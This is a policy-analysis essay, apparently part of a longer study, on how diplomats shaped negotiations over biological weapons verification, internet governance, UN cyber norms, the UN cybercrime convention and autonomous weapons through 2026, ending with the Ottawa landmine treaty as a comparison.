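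The US administration's attitude is easier to separate from the technology, at least partly. In 1991 the first President Bush pressed for chemical inspections while his officials blocked talks on biological ones. A general dislike of arms treaties can't explain that difference, so his administration's view of the technology must have mattered. Between 2000 and 2001, biology hardly changed, but American policy went from reluctant participation to rejection. The change of president therefore probably determined when and how the talks ended.

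It is less likely that a different president could have secured an agreement, since six years of negotiation under Clinton had failed to produce one. Mahley had also led the delegation under Clinton, and Ward's article suggests that officials had serious doubts long before George W. Bush took office.

Biological weapons programs are harder to inspect than chemical ones. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, but a few kilograms of a biological agent could sicken or kill thousands of people, and the equipment to make it might fit in one room. Suppose inspectors can visit 20 randomly chosen sites a year in a country that has one illegal plant. If only 50 chemical plants are large enough to make tonnes of an agent, the inspectors have a 40 percent chance of visiting the illegal one. If 2,000 laboratories and factories could grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria, the chance falls to 1 percent.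 Even if inspectors visit the right site, the staff might have destroyed the culture before they arrive.

Whether this made the protocol worthless depends on what one expects from inspections. Mahley asked whether they would catch cheats, while European governments thought it useful to make cheating riskier and honest programmes easier to recognise. Russia and China strongly opposed outbreak investigations, which suggests they thought inspectors might learn something from them.

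Comparing the two negotiations cannot separate the effect of industry's position from the effect of the technology, because drug companies resisted visits partly over how much an inspector could learn from a tiny sample. Drug companies also weren't pushed towards a treaty by a scandal comparable to Iraq's use of gas.

The two kinds of weapons also differed in legal status. States could lawfully own chemical weapons until the new convention took effect, so the United States and the Soviet Union could declare their stocks and negotiate over destroying them. Biological weapons had been illegal since 1975. A government that still had them would have admitted to breaking the law by declaring them, so it had a strong reason to weaken the inspections instead, as Ward thinks Russia was doing.

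It is also unclear whether the protocol would have failed without the American rejection. Ward says it would have, because Russia, China and Iran would have kept blocking it, but he left the delegation in February 2001, before Tóth's text appeared. Pearson, Dando and Sims, who were arguing for the protocol, report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that speakers representing over 50 of the roughly 55 participating states supported the text as the basis for a decision that July. But a government can support a text as a basis and still plan to demand changes. Because Washington withdrew first, the other governments never had to show whether their remaining demands were serious.

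### The working group since 2022

The biological convention still has no inspectors. In 2022 its members set up a working group to consider seven subjects, including compliance and verification, scientific developments, and international cooperation. They gave it 60 days of substantive meetings over four years and told it to report to a review conference in 2027. It also has to recommend how to set up two permanent mechanisms, one to review scientific advances and one to help countries use biology peacefully. Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil chairs the group, which works by consensus.

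The negotiators mark text green when they have agreed it formally and yellow when they have agreed it only in informal meetings. The share of text marked green or yellow rose from about 60 to 75 percent during the session of February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). By the end of the August session it was 93.5 percent. Delegates usually leave the hardest passages until last, so the talks are further from success than these figures suggest. All the agreed text is also provisional until the group adopts the whole report.

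On the first morning of the August session, delegations objected to paragraphs that they had accepted in informal meetings. Meyer asked why governments sent anyone to the informal meetings, and reminded delegates that "we are paid to find language that can be accepted for everybody". He adjourned early that day. Later in the week he moved most of the work into small groups, which made more progress, though one-person delegations could not follow them all.

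Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, believes most delegations support the overall package and a few are holding it up. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two that had objected in recent sessions. But the United States also objected in August. It questioned wording about legally binding verification and opposed letting donors outside the convention, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for developing countries. Iran and the United States both asked for more time on one proposal.

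Several of the disputes are the same as in the 1990s. Importing countries still want to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment, and exporters still want to decide for themselves what to sell. In August the group agreed a paragraph on transfers by referring to what earlier conferences had said, but left part of the section open. Governments also disagree about whether all verification measures must be legally binding, and whether an annual meeting should be able to take decisions or leave them to the conference held every five years. Even a successful report would not create inspections. On verification, the group is mainly negotiating what a further working group should discuss.

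Staff rotation has made the negotiations harder. Before the 2022 conference, outside organisations helped diplomats learn how scientific advisory bodies work. By February 2026, Guthrie wrote, perhaps only a handful of those diplomats were still taking part, and some speakers were obviously inexperienced. This is one observer's impression, but it fits the earlier evidence about generalists who leave just as they have learned a subject.

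The science is also advancing faster than the negotiations. Meyer opened the August session by mentioning reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to prevent their misuse. He also said the group might need a way for the 2027 conference to put some decisions into effect immediately, since those decisions could otherwise wait until the next conference in 2032.

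The United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* (2026) schedules the last meeting for 7 to 11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was still optimistic, but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), individual delegates had already begun asking whether another forum might work better. One candidate is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. It has no article on peaceful cooperation, so its members could discuss investigations of alleged attacks without first settling the argument over trade.

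## Internet governance and cyber security negotiations

When governments began negotiating over the internet, engineers and companies had already built it and were running it by their own rules. Governments therefore had less control over it than over the chemical industry, where they can order companies to admit inspectors. Foreign ministries had little to do with setting up the system of internet addresses, but they have led the UN talks on how states should behave online.

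### Domain names

Computers use the domain name system to turn a website name such as un.org into a numerical address. The system depends on a short file called the root zone, which lists who operates each ending, such as .org or .fr. Whoever edits this file could in principle make a whole country's web addresses stop working.

In the mid-1990s Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California, managed the internet's address system under a US government research contract, while a private company called Network Solutions sold addresses ending in .com. Many engineers resented the company's monopoly. Postel and others drew up a plan for new endings and competing sellers, and in 1997 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, hosted a signing ceremony for it in Geneva. The State Department's main role was to object, and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright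 complained in a cable that ITU officials had called the meeting without the authority of member governments.

The winning plan came from the White House and the Commerce Department. Ira Magaziner, an adviser to President Clinton, consulted companies and engineers. In June 1998, Commerce invited the private sector to set up a non-profit body to manage internet names. Postel and his lawyers incorporated the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) in California that September. Foreign governments got a committee that could only give advice. Commerce soon signed a contract with ICANN and kept the right to approve every change to the root zone.

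Other governments disliked this arrangement, and their diplomats tried to change it at a UN summit in Tunis in November 2005. Brazil, China and Iran wanted an intergovernmental body to oversee the system, and the European Union had moved partway towards their position. Shortly before the summit, the US secretaries of state and commerce wrote to the British foreign secretary, whose country held the EU presidency, asking the Europeans to reconsider. The summit left ICANN unchanged and created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting that makes no decisions. American diplomats may well have affected this outcome, but their task was easy because the Commerce Department would have kept its powers if no agreement had been reached.

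Commerce also decided when to give those powers up. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American surveillance, which made US control of the root zone harder to defend. In March 2014 Commerce offered to end its role if the companies, engineers, campaigners and officials who took part in ICANN could agree on a replacement. It ruled out any plan that put governments or an intergovernmental organisation in charge. The participants spent two years on a proposal. Senator Ted Cruz tried to stop the handover in Congress, and four US states sued. A federal judge refused to intervene, and the contract lapsed on 1 October 2016.

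Foreign governments gained a little from the new rules. ICANN's board now needs a 60 percent vote to reject advice that the governments' committee has adopted by consensus. The committee could already obstruct companies. In 2012 the retailer Amazon applied to run the domain ending .amazon, and Brazil and Peru, which share the Amazon region, objected. The committee advised against the application, and ICANN rejected it in 2014. Brazilian and Peruvian diplomats delayed Amazon for years, but after an independent panel criticised the rejection, ICANN's board let the company have the name in 2019.

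### The Dubai conference

In December 2012 about 150 countries met in Dubai to revise a 1988 ITU treaty on how telephone networks in different countries exchange traffic. The State Department led the American delegation, but the delegation's head, Terry Kramer, was a former Vodafone executive with the temporary rank of ambassador. The delegation had over a hundred members, many of them from companies. Both houses of Congress had voted unanimously to oppose greater government control of the internet. In Putnam's terms, the American win-set (the range of agreements that would be accepted at home) was small, and Kramer had little chance of enlarging it.

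Russia and several Arab states proposed giving all governments equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and numbers. Someone leaked the text, and the sponsors withdrew it within days. The provisions that remained were much milder. One article asked states to try to prevent the spread of unsolicited bulk messages, and another covered network security. A non-binding resolution attached to the treaty encouraged the ITU to play a larger role in internet matters.

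The treaty's article on bulk messages was vague enough to support opposing views. American officials feared that governments would use it to justify inspecting what people wrote. Its supporters could reply that the treaty explicitly excluded content, and that spam was expensive for countries with slow, costly connections.

The way the chairman and delegates handled the final sessions made an agreement harder to reach. The ITU's secretary-general had promised that the conference would work by consensus. Late one night the chairman asked delegates to show whether they supported the internet resolution, said he only wanted a sense of the room, and then treated the resolution as adopted. The next evening delegates argued over a line in the preamble about states' right of access to telecommunication services. Iran called for a vote, and the line passed by 77 to 33. Kramer then announced that the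 United States would not sign.

Eighty-nine states signed, including Russia, China, Brazil and South Korea. Another 55 eligible states did not sign at the conference, including Japan, India, Kenya and most of Europe. A more careful chairman might have won over some Europeans by dropping the resolution, though probably not the United States.

The new treaty took effect in 2015 for the states that accepted it, while the others stayed with the 1988 version. The split has made little visible difference to how the internet works, because networks exchange most traffic under private contracts. ITU expert groups have since failed to agree on whether to revise the treaty again.

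### Rules for how states behave

Diplomats had much more control over the UN talks on what states may do to each other's computers. Russia first raised the subject in 1998 and has wanted a treaty ever since. *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart, 2026) suggests that Russia hoped partly to restrain the American lead in technology and partly to control what people read online. Painter is a former American cyber diplomat, so the account is informed but comes from one side.

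The UN General Assembly assigned cyber security first to small groups of governmental experts and later to open-ended working groups, which any member state could join.

| Body | Years | Members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert group | 2004–05 | 15 | No agreement |
| Second expert group | 2009–10 | 15 | First agreed report |
| Third expert group | 2012–13 | 15 | Agreement that international law applies in cyberspace |
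| Fourth expert group | 2014–15 | 20 | Eleven voluntary norms |
| Fifth expert group | 2016–17 | 25 | No agreement |
| Sixth expert group | 2019–21 | 25 | Advice on how to apply the norms |
| First open-ended group | 2019–21 | All UN members | Endorsement of the earlier work |
| Second open-ended group | 2021–25 | All UN members | Agreement on a permanent body |

According to Pavlova and colleagues, Russia intended the first expert group to lead to treaty negotiations. In the second group, the United States tried to avoid a treaty by joining Russia in proposing voluntary norms and confidence-building measures (steps to prevent misunderstandings, such as exchanging contact details). Later groups built on these proposals. This is fairly good evidence that negotiators influenced the form of the rules, because Russia had wanted binding rules from the start, but the American alternative became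 the basis for the next fifteen years of talks.

The 2017 group failed mainly over international law. The United States wanted the report to say more about how self-defence, countermeasures and the laws of war applied to cyber operations. Cuba's expert objected publicly that this would legitimise military action in cyberspace, and Russia and China reportedly had similar concerns. Michele Markoff, the American expert, accused unnamed colleagues of wanting states to be able to act without limits. She had also represented the United States in the successful 2015 group, so a change of American negotiator can't explain the failure. Relations between the United States and Russia had become much worse since 2015.

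In 2018 Russia and the United States each proposed a new body, and the General Assembly approved both. Diplomats then had to cover two sets of meetings on much the same subject, which was expensive for small countries. But the open-ended group let most of those countries take part in the negotiations for the first time.

### How diplomats wrote one norm

One of the eleven norms of 2015 protects critical infrastructure, meaning services such as electricity, water and hospitals. American officials had been promoting such a rule. In a speech in Seoul in May 2015, shortly before the expert group finished its work, Secretary of State John Kerry said that no country should conduct or knowingly support online activity that intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure.

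The group kept most of this wording but added a condition. Under the agreed norm, a state should not conduct or knowingly support such activity "contrary to its obligations under international law". A government could therefore claim that its attack was lawful, for instance as self-defence. The condition also allows for attacks in wartime, when a power station can sometimes be a legitimate target. The group's drafts are not public, so it is hard to know who asked for the condition, which the American military had as much reason to want as the Russian military.

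Kerry also called for a ban on stealing trade secrets for commercial gain, but the eleven norms did not include one. President Obama and Xi Jinping agreed on a version of it themselves in September 2015. Chinese hacking of American companies fell, but the security company FireEye found that the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

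On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on states to be guided by the experts' report, which contained the infrastructure norm. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. In an article for Just Security, Alexander Seger, who used to run the secretariat of a rival cybercrime treaty, lists this attack among many Russian operations.

The norm also arguably allows a government to break into critical networks as long as it causes no damage. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of energy, water and transport companies, apparently to be ready to disrupt them in a crisis.

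Victims now cite the norms when they accuse other governments, which makes it easier for allies to issue a joint condemnation. There is little direct evidence that the norms have prevented attacks, because nobody outside a government can count the operations its leaders decided against, and fear of retaliation could explain their restraint just as well. The known cases suggest that the norms don't stop a determined state.

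The diplomats who negotiate these rules also don't carry out the cyber operations. Devanny notes in a RUSI commentary that much of what cyber diplomats discuss concerns the work of armed forces and intelligence agencies, which have their own views on what policy should be. A foreign ministry may promise restraint without knowing which foreign networks its country's intelligence service has entered.

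### The permanent mechanism

The second open-ended group agreed in July 2025 to create a permanent UN body, now called the Global Mechanism. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, describes it as the first permanent UN body to consider cyber security as an international security issue. Reaching consensus required concessions. ORF America's *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* reports that negotiators weakened the language on putting the norms into practice. Pavlova and colleagues add that China had a paragraph removed suggesting that states were responsible for proxies, such as criminal hackers, operating from their territory.

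The new body spent much of its first meeting, in March 2026, arguing about procedure. Delegates elected Egriselda López, an ambassador from El Salvador, as chair. Russia did not oppose her but complained about how states had approved her candidacy beforehand (Digital Watch, *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*, 2026). Iran and Russia then wanted to change the wording of one agenda item to match a paragraph of an earlier report. The EU and Canada refused, and the United States reserved its position (Digital Watch, *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*).

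These arguments matter because the body decides everything by consensus, so a state that gets a phrase into the agenda can keep returning to it for years. López still had some freedom to act alone. When Russia tried to complicate the choice of officials to run the two specialised groups, she used authority that states had already given her to appoint them herself.

At the first full session in July, Russia again pressed for legally binding agreements, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) instead emphasised practical cooperation in *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026). The specialised groups were due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026 and would probably discuss whether states need new binding rules.

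Private companies own most of the networks these talks concern, but any state can object to a company or campaign group attending. Global Partners Digital (2026), which campaigns on digital rights, complained that states were objecting so often that the procedure had become a general bar to non-governmental participation.

### The cybercrime convention

Russia had more success in getting a treaty on cybercrime. In 2001 members of the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation) and several other countries had concluded the Budapest Convention, which helps police obtain electronic evidence from abroad. Russia took part in the drafting but never signed. It objected that a provision on access to data across borders threatened its sovereignty. Seger, who worked for the Budapest system for years, thinks this objection was a pretext and that Russia mainly wanted control over information. Russian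 officials would describe their motives very differently.

Russian diplomats lobbied for a UN treaty on cybercrime at a crime conference in Brazil in 2010. Western governments replied that countries needed training and help with investigations rather than years of negotiation. As a compromise, the UN set up an expert group, which met seven times over the next decade without agreeing that the world needed a new treaty. Russia circulated a full draft in 2017, and in 2019 it asked the General Assembly to start negotiations.

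A UN General Assembly committee approved the request by 88 votes to 58. The full Assembly approved it on 27 December 2019 by 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2019). The 79 votes in favour came from 41 percent of UN members, which was enough because abstentions and absences do not count. Russia could not have started the talks this way in a body that worked by consensus.

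The United States, Britain and most of the EU had voted against holding the talks but decided to take part. Staying away could have denied the talks legitimacy, but it risked letting Russia and its allies write the treaty. The Assembly's rules then helped them, because any decision on substance would need a two-thirds majority if consensus failed, so neither side could easily impose its own text.

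Russia's draft of the UN cybercrime treaty covered a very wide range of conduct, including "extremist" activity and the use of digital data to mislead people. The final treaty mostly covers hacking, fraud, child sexual abuse material and the sharing of evidence, and its main provisions come from the Budapest Convention. Iran, with Russian support, tried and failed to remove the treaty's human rights safeguards. The General Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote on 24 December 2024, and the head of the UN's crime office called it a "major victory for multilateralism" (United Nations, *UN General Assembly adopts landmark convention on cybercrime*, 2024).

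The treaty therefore exists because Russia persisted, but negotiators from countries in the Budapest Convention largely determined its contents. Both sides changed the result without any obvious shift in the balance of power. Pavlova and colleagues attribute the sudden agreement at the end more to fatigue than to a real convergence of views. They also say that small countries struggled to staff this negotiation and the cyber security talks at the same time.

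Career diplomats shared this work with officials from other parts of government. On the American side, specialists from other agencies worked alongside the State Department's law enforcement bureau. According to a document on the website of the Russian Embassy in Bangladesh, a group under the Prosecutor General's Office prepared Russia's position, and the foreign ministry was only one of its members. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that Russia first announced its draft in 2016 at a forum for security chiefs that its domestic intelligence service organised.

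### Signatures and ratifications

The convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. In May 2026 Pavlova and colleagues wrote that it was losing momentum, and listed India, Indonesia, Mexico, Germany, Japan and Canada among the major economies that had not signed. Four of those six have since signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, which records 13 new signatures in one week of September 2026.

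A comparison of the database with the 2019 vote shows that at least 28 of the 60 states that voted against starting the talks had signed the treaty by the end of September 2026. They include Britain, France, Germany and Australia.

The UN Cybercrime Convention cannot take effect until 40 states ratify it. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories on 4 December but only three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Qatar refused to be bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images. Russia plans to ratify with its own reservations.

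The United States has not signed the convention, which will be far less useful without it because American companies hold much of the electronic evidence that foreign police want. The Budapest Convention, which the United States has joined, had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Cameroon and Rwanda voted for Russia's proposal in 2019 and have since joined it. American diplomacy may have contributed to the Budapest Convention's growth. Love-Grayer told Congress that the State Department has paid for a Council of Europe programme that helps developing countries prepare to join.

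When governments adopted the UN Cybercrime Convention, they agreed to negotiate a supplementary protocol, and they are already arguing about it. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes Russian proposals to revive many of the offences Russia failed to get into the convention, and a Chinese proposal to criminalise deliberately spreading false information with AI. The EU wants evidence that the convention has gaps before states add anything, and Britain, Norway and New Zealand have made similar arguments. The next meeting is in January 2027.

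They also disagree about how campaign groups and other outsiders may take part in the conference that will oversee the treaty, and in January 2026 negotiators failed to settle the rules. Some proposals could restrict what outsiders say about particular countries, which would make it difficult for them to report that a government was using the treaty against its critics.

### Who sets the terms

Supporters of the "multi-stakeholder" model think governments should share decisions about the internet with companies, engineers and civil society groups. They argue that the people who run the networks understand them best and that governments would use greater control to censor the internet. Russia and China prefer a system in which states decide. Critics of the multi-stakeholder model fairly point out that its meetings are open to everyone in theory but favour those who can afford to attend, and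 that many of the most powerful companies are American.

One could conclude from this history that diplomacy hardly matters when private bodies run the technology. In February 2022, after Russia invaded, Ukraine asked ICANN to disable the .ru domain. ICANN refused within days, saying it had to remain neutral. The Dubai treaty also changed very little, although 89 states signed it.

The other reading is that governments decide how much freedom the private bodies have. ICANN exists because the US government asked for it, and it became independent on terms set by the Commerce Department. European governments showed a similar power in 2018, when the EU's new data protection law led ICANN to stop requiring the publication of many domain owners' names and addresses.

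The second reading is more convincing about governments than about diplomats. The Commerce Department could offer or withhold a contract, and the EU could fine companies that broke its law. The diplomats in Tunis and Dubai had no such powers and mostly defended or attacked arrangements that other people had made. Their work still mattered, because a different result in Tunis might have given governments a formal role in running the root zone.

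Diplomats have had more influence where companies cannot act alone. No company can authorise a French prosecutor to obtain evidence in Brazil or promise that an army will not attack power stations. AI companies can agree on safety tests among themselves, but they likewise cannot commit their governments to report military accidents or admit foreign inspectors.

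## Negotiations on autonomous weapons

Only governments can promise that their armies will keep a person in charge of a weapon. Diplomats in Geneva have been discussing such a promise since 2014 for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without anyone approving each strike. Once a soldier switches on an autonomous weapon, it searches for anything that fits a stored description, such as the shape of a tank. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the soldier may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when. A remotely piloted drone isn't autonomous if a person chooses its targets, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

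The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, so an attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. Russia argues that these laws are enough and that the weapons could make war less harmful. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, wants new rules because commanders may be unable to predict or limit what such a weapon does.

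The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. The members can add protocols on particular weapons, as they have for mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any of them can stop a new protocol, but none has to join a protocol that the others adopt.

### From informal meetings to a three-year mandate

The first informal meeting took place in May 2014, and in 2016 the members created a group of governmental experts. In 2019 they endorsed a set of guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for the use of these weapons. At the review conference in December 2021, dozens of states wanted to negotiate binding rules, but Russia, the United States and others objected. The American delegation preferred a non-binding text, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung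 sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. The conference sent the subject back to the expert group.

In 2023 the group worked into the early hours on its report. A Pakistani diplomat who was there recalled at a later session that delegations repeatedly could not "live with" large chunks of good text and ended up deleting almost everything (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

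That November, the members gave the group a longer mandate. It had until 2026 to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the instrument's nature. Governments that opposed a treaty could therefore help write the elements without accepting that a treaty would follow.

The consensus rule also lets a state obstruct a meeting before members reach the main subject. Russia objected to observers at the convention's annual meeting in 2023, so the members had to hold the whole meeting informally and negotiate its outcome behind closed doors. In 2024 Russia spoke six times during the opening procedural items before the meeting again became informal, according to the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024). The members cut the 2025 meeting from three days to one, skipped the general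 debate and finished in 31 minutes.

### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the expert group for all three years. He wrote a rolling text from the states' proposals and revised it through 30 days of formal meetings and many private consultations. In March 2026 the Russian delegate asked for a draft report by early June, because his government's departments needed time to study it. In den Bosch circulated a revised rolling text on 5 June and the draft report on 7 July, nearly eight weeks before the last session.

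The elements begin with a definition, which depends on what a weapon can do rather than what its designers intended. Before the group adopted it, in den Bosch read his interpretation into the record, according to a United Nations transcript. If officers identify an enemy convoy and send a drone to destroy it, the drone would seem to fall outside the definition because the officers chose the target. If they instead tell the drone to destroy any armoured vehicle it finds in a valley, the definition covers it because the drone selects which vehicles to attack. No delegation challenged his interpretation when he invited comments. A later negotiator who wants a narrower definition will have to argue against that interpretation.

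The other elements affirm that the laws of war apply and restrict weapons that cannot comply with them. They also require human judgement and control, and include measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

The July draft went further and required these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC urged governments to keep those requirements and add a ban on weapons that target people. It also wanted to restore a limit from earlier versions of the rolling text, which restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus can be a lawful target while it carries soldiers but return to civilian use within hours, and a weapon might not detect the change.

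In the last week, Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on cuts to the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what the group removed, including the four requirements that the ICRC wanted to keep, the references to design and development, and a mention of ethics. The United States also wanted more flexibility over how people exercise their judgement, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Austria's delegate complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

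On Friday 4 September, in den Bosch "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and the group adopted the report early on Saturday. Türkiye had said it would join the consensus only on certain understandings, including that the word "must" in the text merely restated each state's existing obligations. It also repeated its view that the work should not lead to a binding instrument.

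### The review conference of November 2026

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its members, but a majority cannot start negotiations there. Russia told a preparatory meeting that the expert group should remain a forum for discussions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria replied that another mandate for discussions would settle nothing.

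Before the conference opened on 16 November, seven small and middle-sized states formally proposed negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

| Government | Rules it wanted | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| The seven states | A binding protocol | One year |
| France | A mixture of binding and non-binding provisions | Not reported |
| Germany | A binding protocol if everyone could agree, otherwise possibly something weaker | By the end of 2028 |
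| United States | No binding rules | Five years |
| Russia | No new restrictions | Further discussion |
| **Mandate adopted** | An instrument whose legal status is undecided | Two years |

Reports differ on whether France and Germany opposed a binding law. The Guardian listed both as opponents, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. But the German foreign ministry told the news site heise online that it was willing to negotiate a binding protocol, according to a copy of the article in HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*. The two governments seem to have been willing to settle for less than a treaty without opposing one.

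On the first day, Russia objected to observers, including the European Union, and the delegates had to continue informally. On Thursday, Russia demanded changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. The dispute over attendance also angered Egypt, which has signed the convention but not ratified it, and its delegation shouted at the conference president on the last day.

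The president was Julien Thöni, a Swiss career diplomat. The Permanent Mission of Switzerland's *Universalisation* (2025) gives his surname as Thöni, although A News called him "Julien Thorneycroft" in its report on the outcome. Thöni and Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the committee on new weapons, got the delegations to accept a minimal compromise. The all-night talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

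The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The seven states had wanted one year and the United States five, so the timetable is much closer to what the seven wanted. In return, they accepted a mandate that does not guarantee a treaty. The dispute also used up the time the conference would ordinarily have spent reviewing how well states follow the existing protocols. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted this.

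### "Negotiate" and "elaborate"

Thöni said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak. The conference told the experts to "elaborate" an instrument instead. A government that agrees to negotiate usually accepts that the talks should end in a deal, and the seven states could not get the United States or Russia to accept that. Agreeing to "elaborate" an instrument lets a government help draft it and still deny that it ever wanted a treaty.

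The choice between "elaborate" and "negotiate" may matter less than one would expect from the argument over it. The UN General Assembly's 2019 mandate on cybercrime also used "elaborate", and it led to a binding treaty. In 2007 the members of the weapons convention agreed to "negotiate" a proposal on cluster munitions, but they gave up in 2011 without an agreement.

The cybercrime mandate named a convention as its goal, while the November 2026 mandate names only an instrument. That instrument could still be a treaty. In 2002 the members of the weapons convention agreed to negotiate an "instrument" on unexploded munitions and adopted it as a binding protocol the next year.

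The decision on legal status is now due in 2028 and will still require consensus. If one government refuses a binding protocol, the others will have to accept a non-binding text or no agreement. Governments that do not want a treaty therefore lost little by agreeing to the mandate. They can also use the two years to weaken the text, as they did in September.

In October 2026, 163 states voted for a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, which needs only a majority to adopt a resolution. At least 35 of those states must be outside the weapons convention, which has 128 members. Fewer states support a treaty, because a state can vote to negotiate an instrument and still want a non-binding one. In November, only about 100 countries supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, according to Khaama Press.

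The UN General Assembly could have started treaty negotiations itself, as it did on cybercrime. Instead, its previous resolution asked members of the weapons convention to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiations". Many governments prefer to keep the subject in a forum where the main military powers take part. Russia has called the convention the best possible platform for it, probably because Russia has a veto there.

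### What the diplomats changed

The United States and Russia seem to have a settled interest in opposing a treaty. Both governments opposed one in 2021, when the United States had a different president, and again in 2026. Both are also developing autonomous weapons. During the conference, the American delegation mentioned that Presidents Trump and Xi had just discussed human control over such weapons, but it would not commit to binding rules. A more persuasive Austrian or Brazilian ambassador probably couldn't have changed the American and Russian positions.

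Diplomats had more influence over what the group could achieve within those limits. In 2023 the group deleted most of its text overnight. In 2026 it kept a definition and a requirement for human control, although the United States and Russia were no keener on a treaty. In den Bosch had refused to spend the group's time on what should follow its mandate, which let states discuss a clause without also fighting over whether it would become law. His long preparation probably helped too.

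But the chair also had three years, while earlier chairs had one-year mandates. And the objectors accepted the text only after removing much of what they disliked. A skilled chair and a weak text can both make it easier for governments to agree, and the public record doesn't show which mattered more.

Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegation had looked for wording that everyone could accept. The Guardian did not name the diplomats, and some may have represented governments hostile to Russia. Even if their account was accurate, the American delegates may only have been following more flexible instructions.

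Thöni may have been unusually well prepared to deal with Moscow. He trained partly at the Swiss embassy there and later covered relations with Russia, according to Peace Talks' *Julien Thöni*. There is no public evidence that this helped. The reduction from five years to two is the clearest sign that he, Schialer and the seven states affected the result, but Washington gave up little by accepting it, since it could still object in 2028.

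### How Canada took landmines out of the convention

Diplomats have avoided this consensus rule before. In May 1996, after a long review conference, the convention's members tightened its rules on landmines but did not ban them. Campaigners and several governments, including Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Mexico, wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or disturbs them.

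That October, Canada's foreign ministry hosted a conference in Ottawa for governments that said they supported a ban. Career officials suggested that the foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, call for a separate treaty. In his closing speech on 5 October, he invited everyone back to Ottawa to sign one by the end of 1997. The treaty did not yet exist, and Canada had told only a few outsiders about the invitation in advance. Several large governments were annoyed, partly because they had wanted to keep the issue in the Conference on Disarmament, where any of them could have blocked a ban.

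Austria wrote the first draft of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, and its diplomats revised it as other governments commented. Meetings followed in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels. States had to endorse a declaration in favour of a ban to take full part in the final negotiations, held in Oslo in September 1997. If delegates there could not reach consensus, they could decide by a two-thirds vote. These rules made it much harder for opponents to join the talks only to weaken the text.

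In Oslo, the United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and for a delay before parts of the treaty applied. The other delegations refused, and the Americans withdrew. The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September, and 122 states signed it in December. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join.

This is one of the strongest cases of diplomats changing an outcome. The balance of power was the same in October 1996 as in May, but a few officials and their minister changed the forum, the voting rule and the deadline. They couldn't have done it alone. Campaigners had spent years building public support, and mines were killing and maiming thousands of civilians a year. No official could have issued that invitation without Axworthy's decision.

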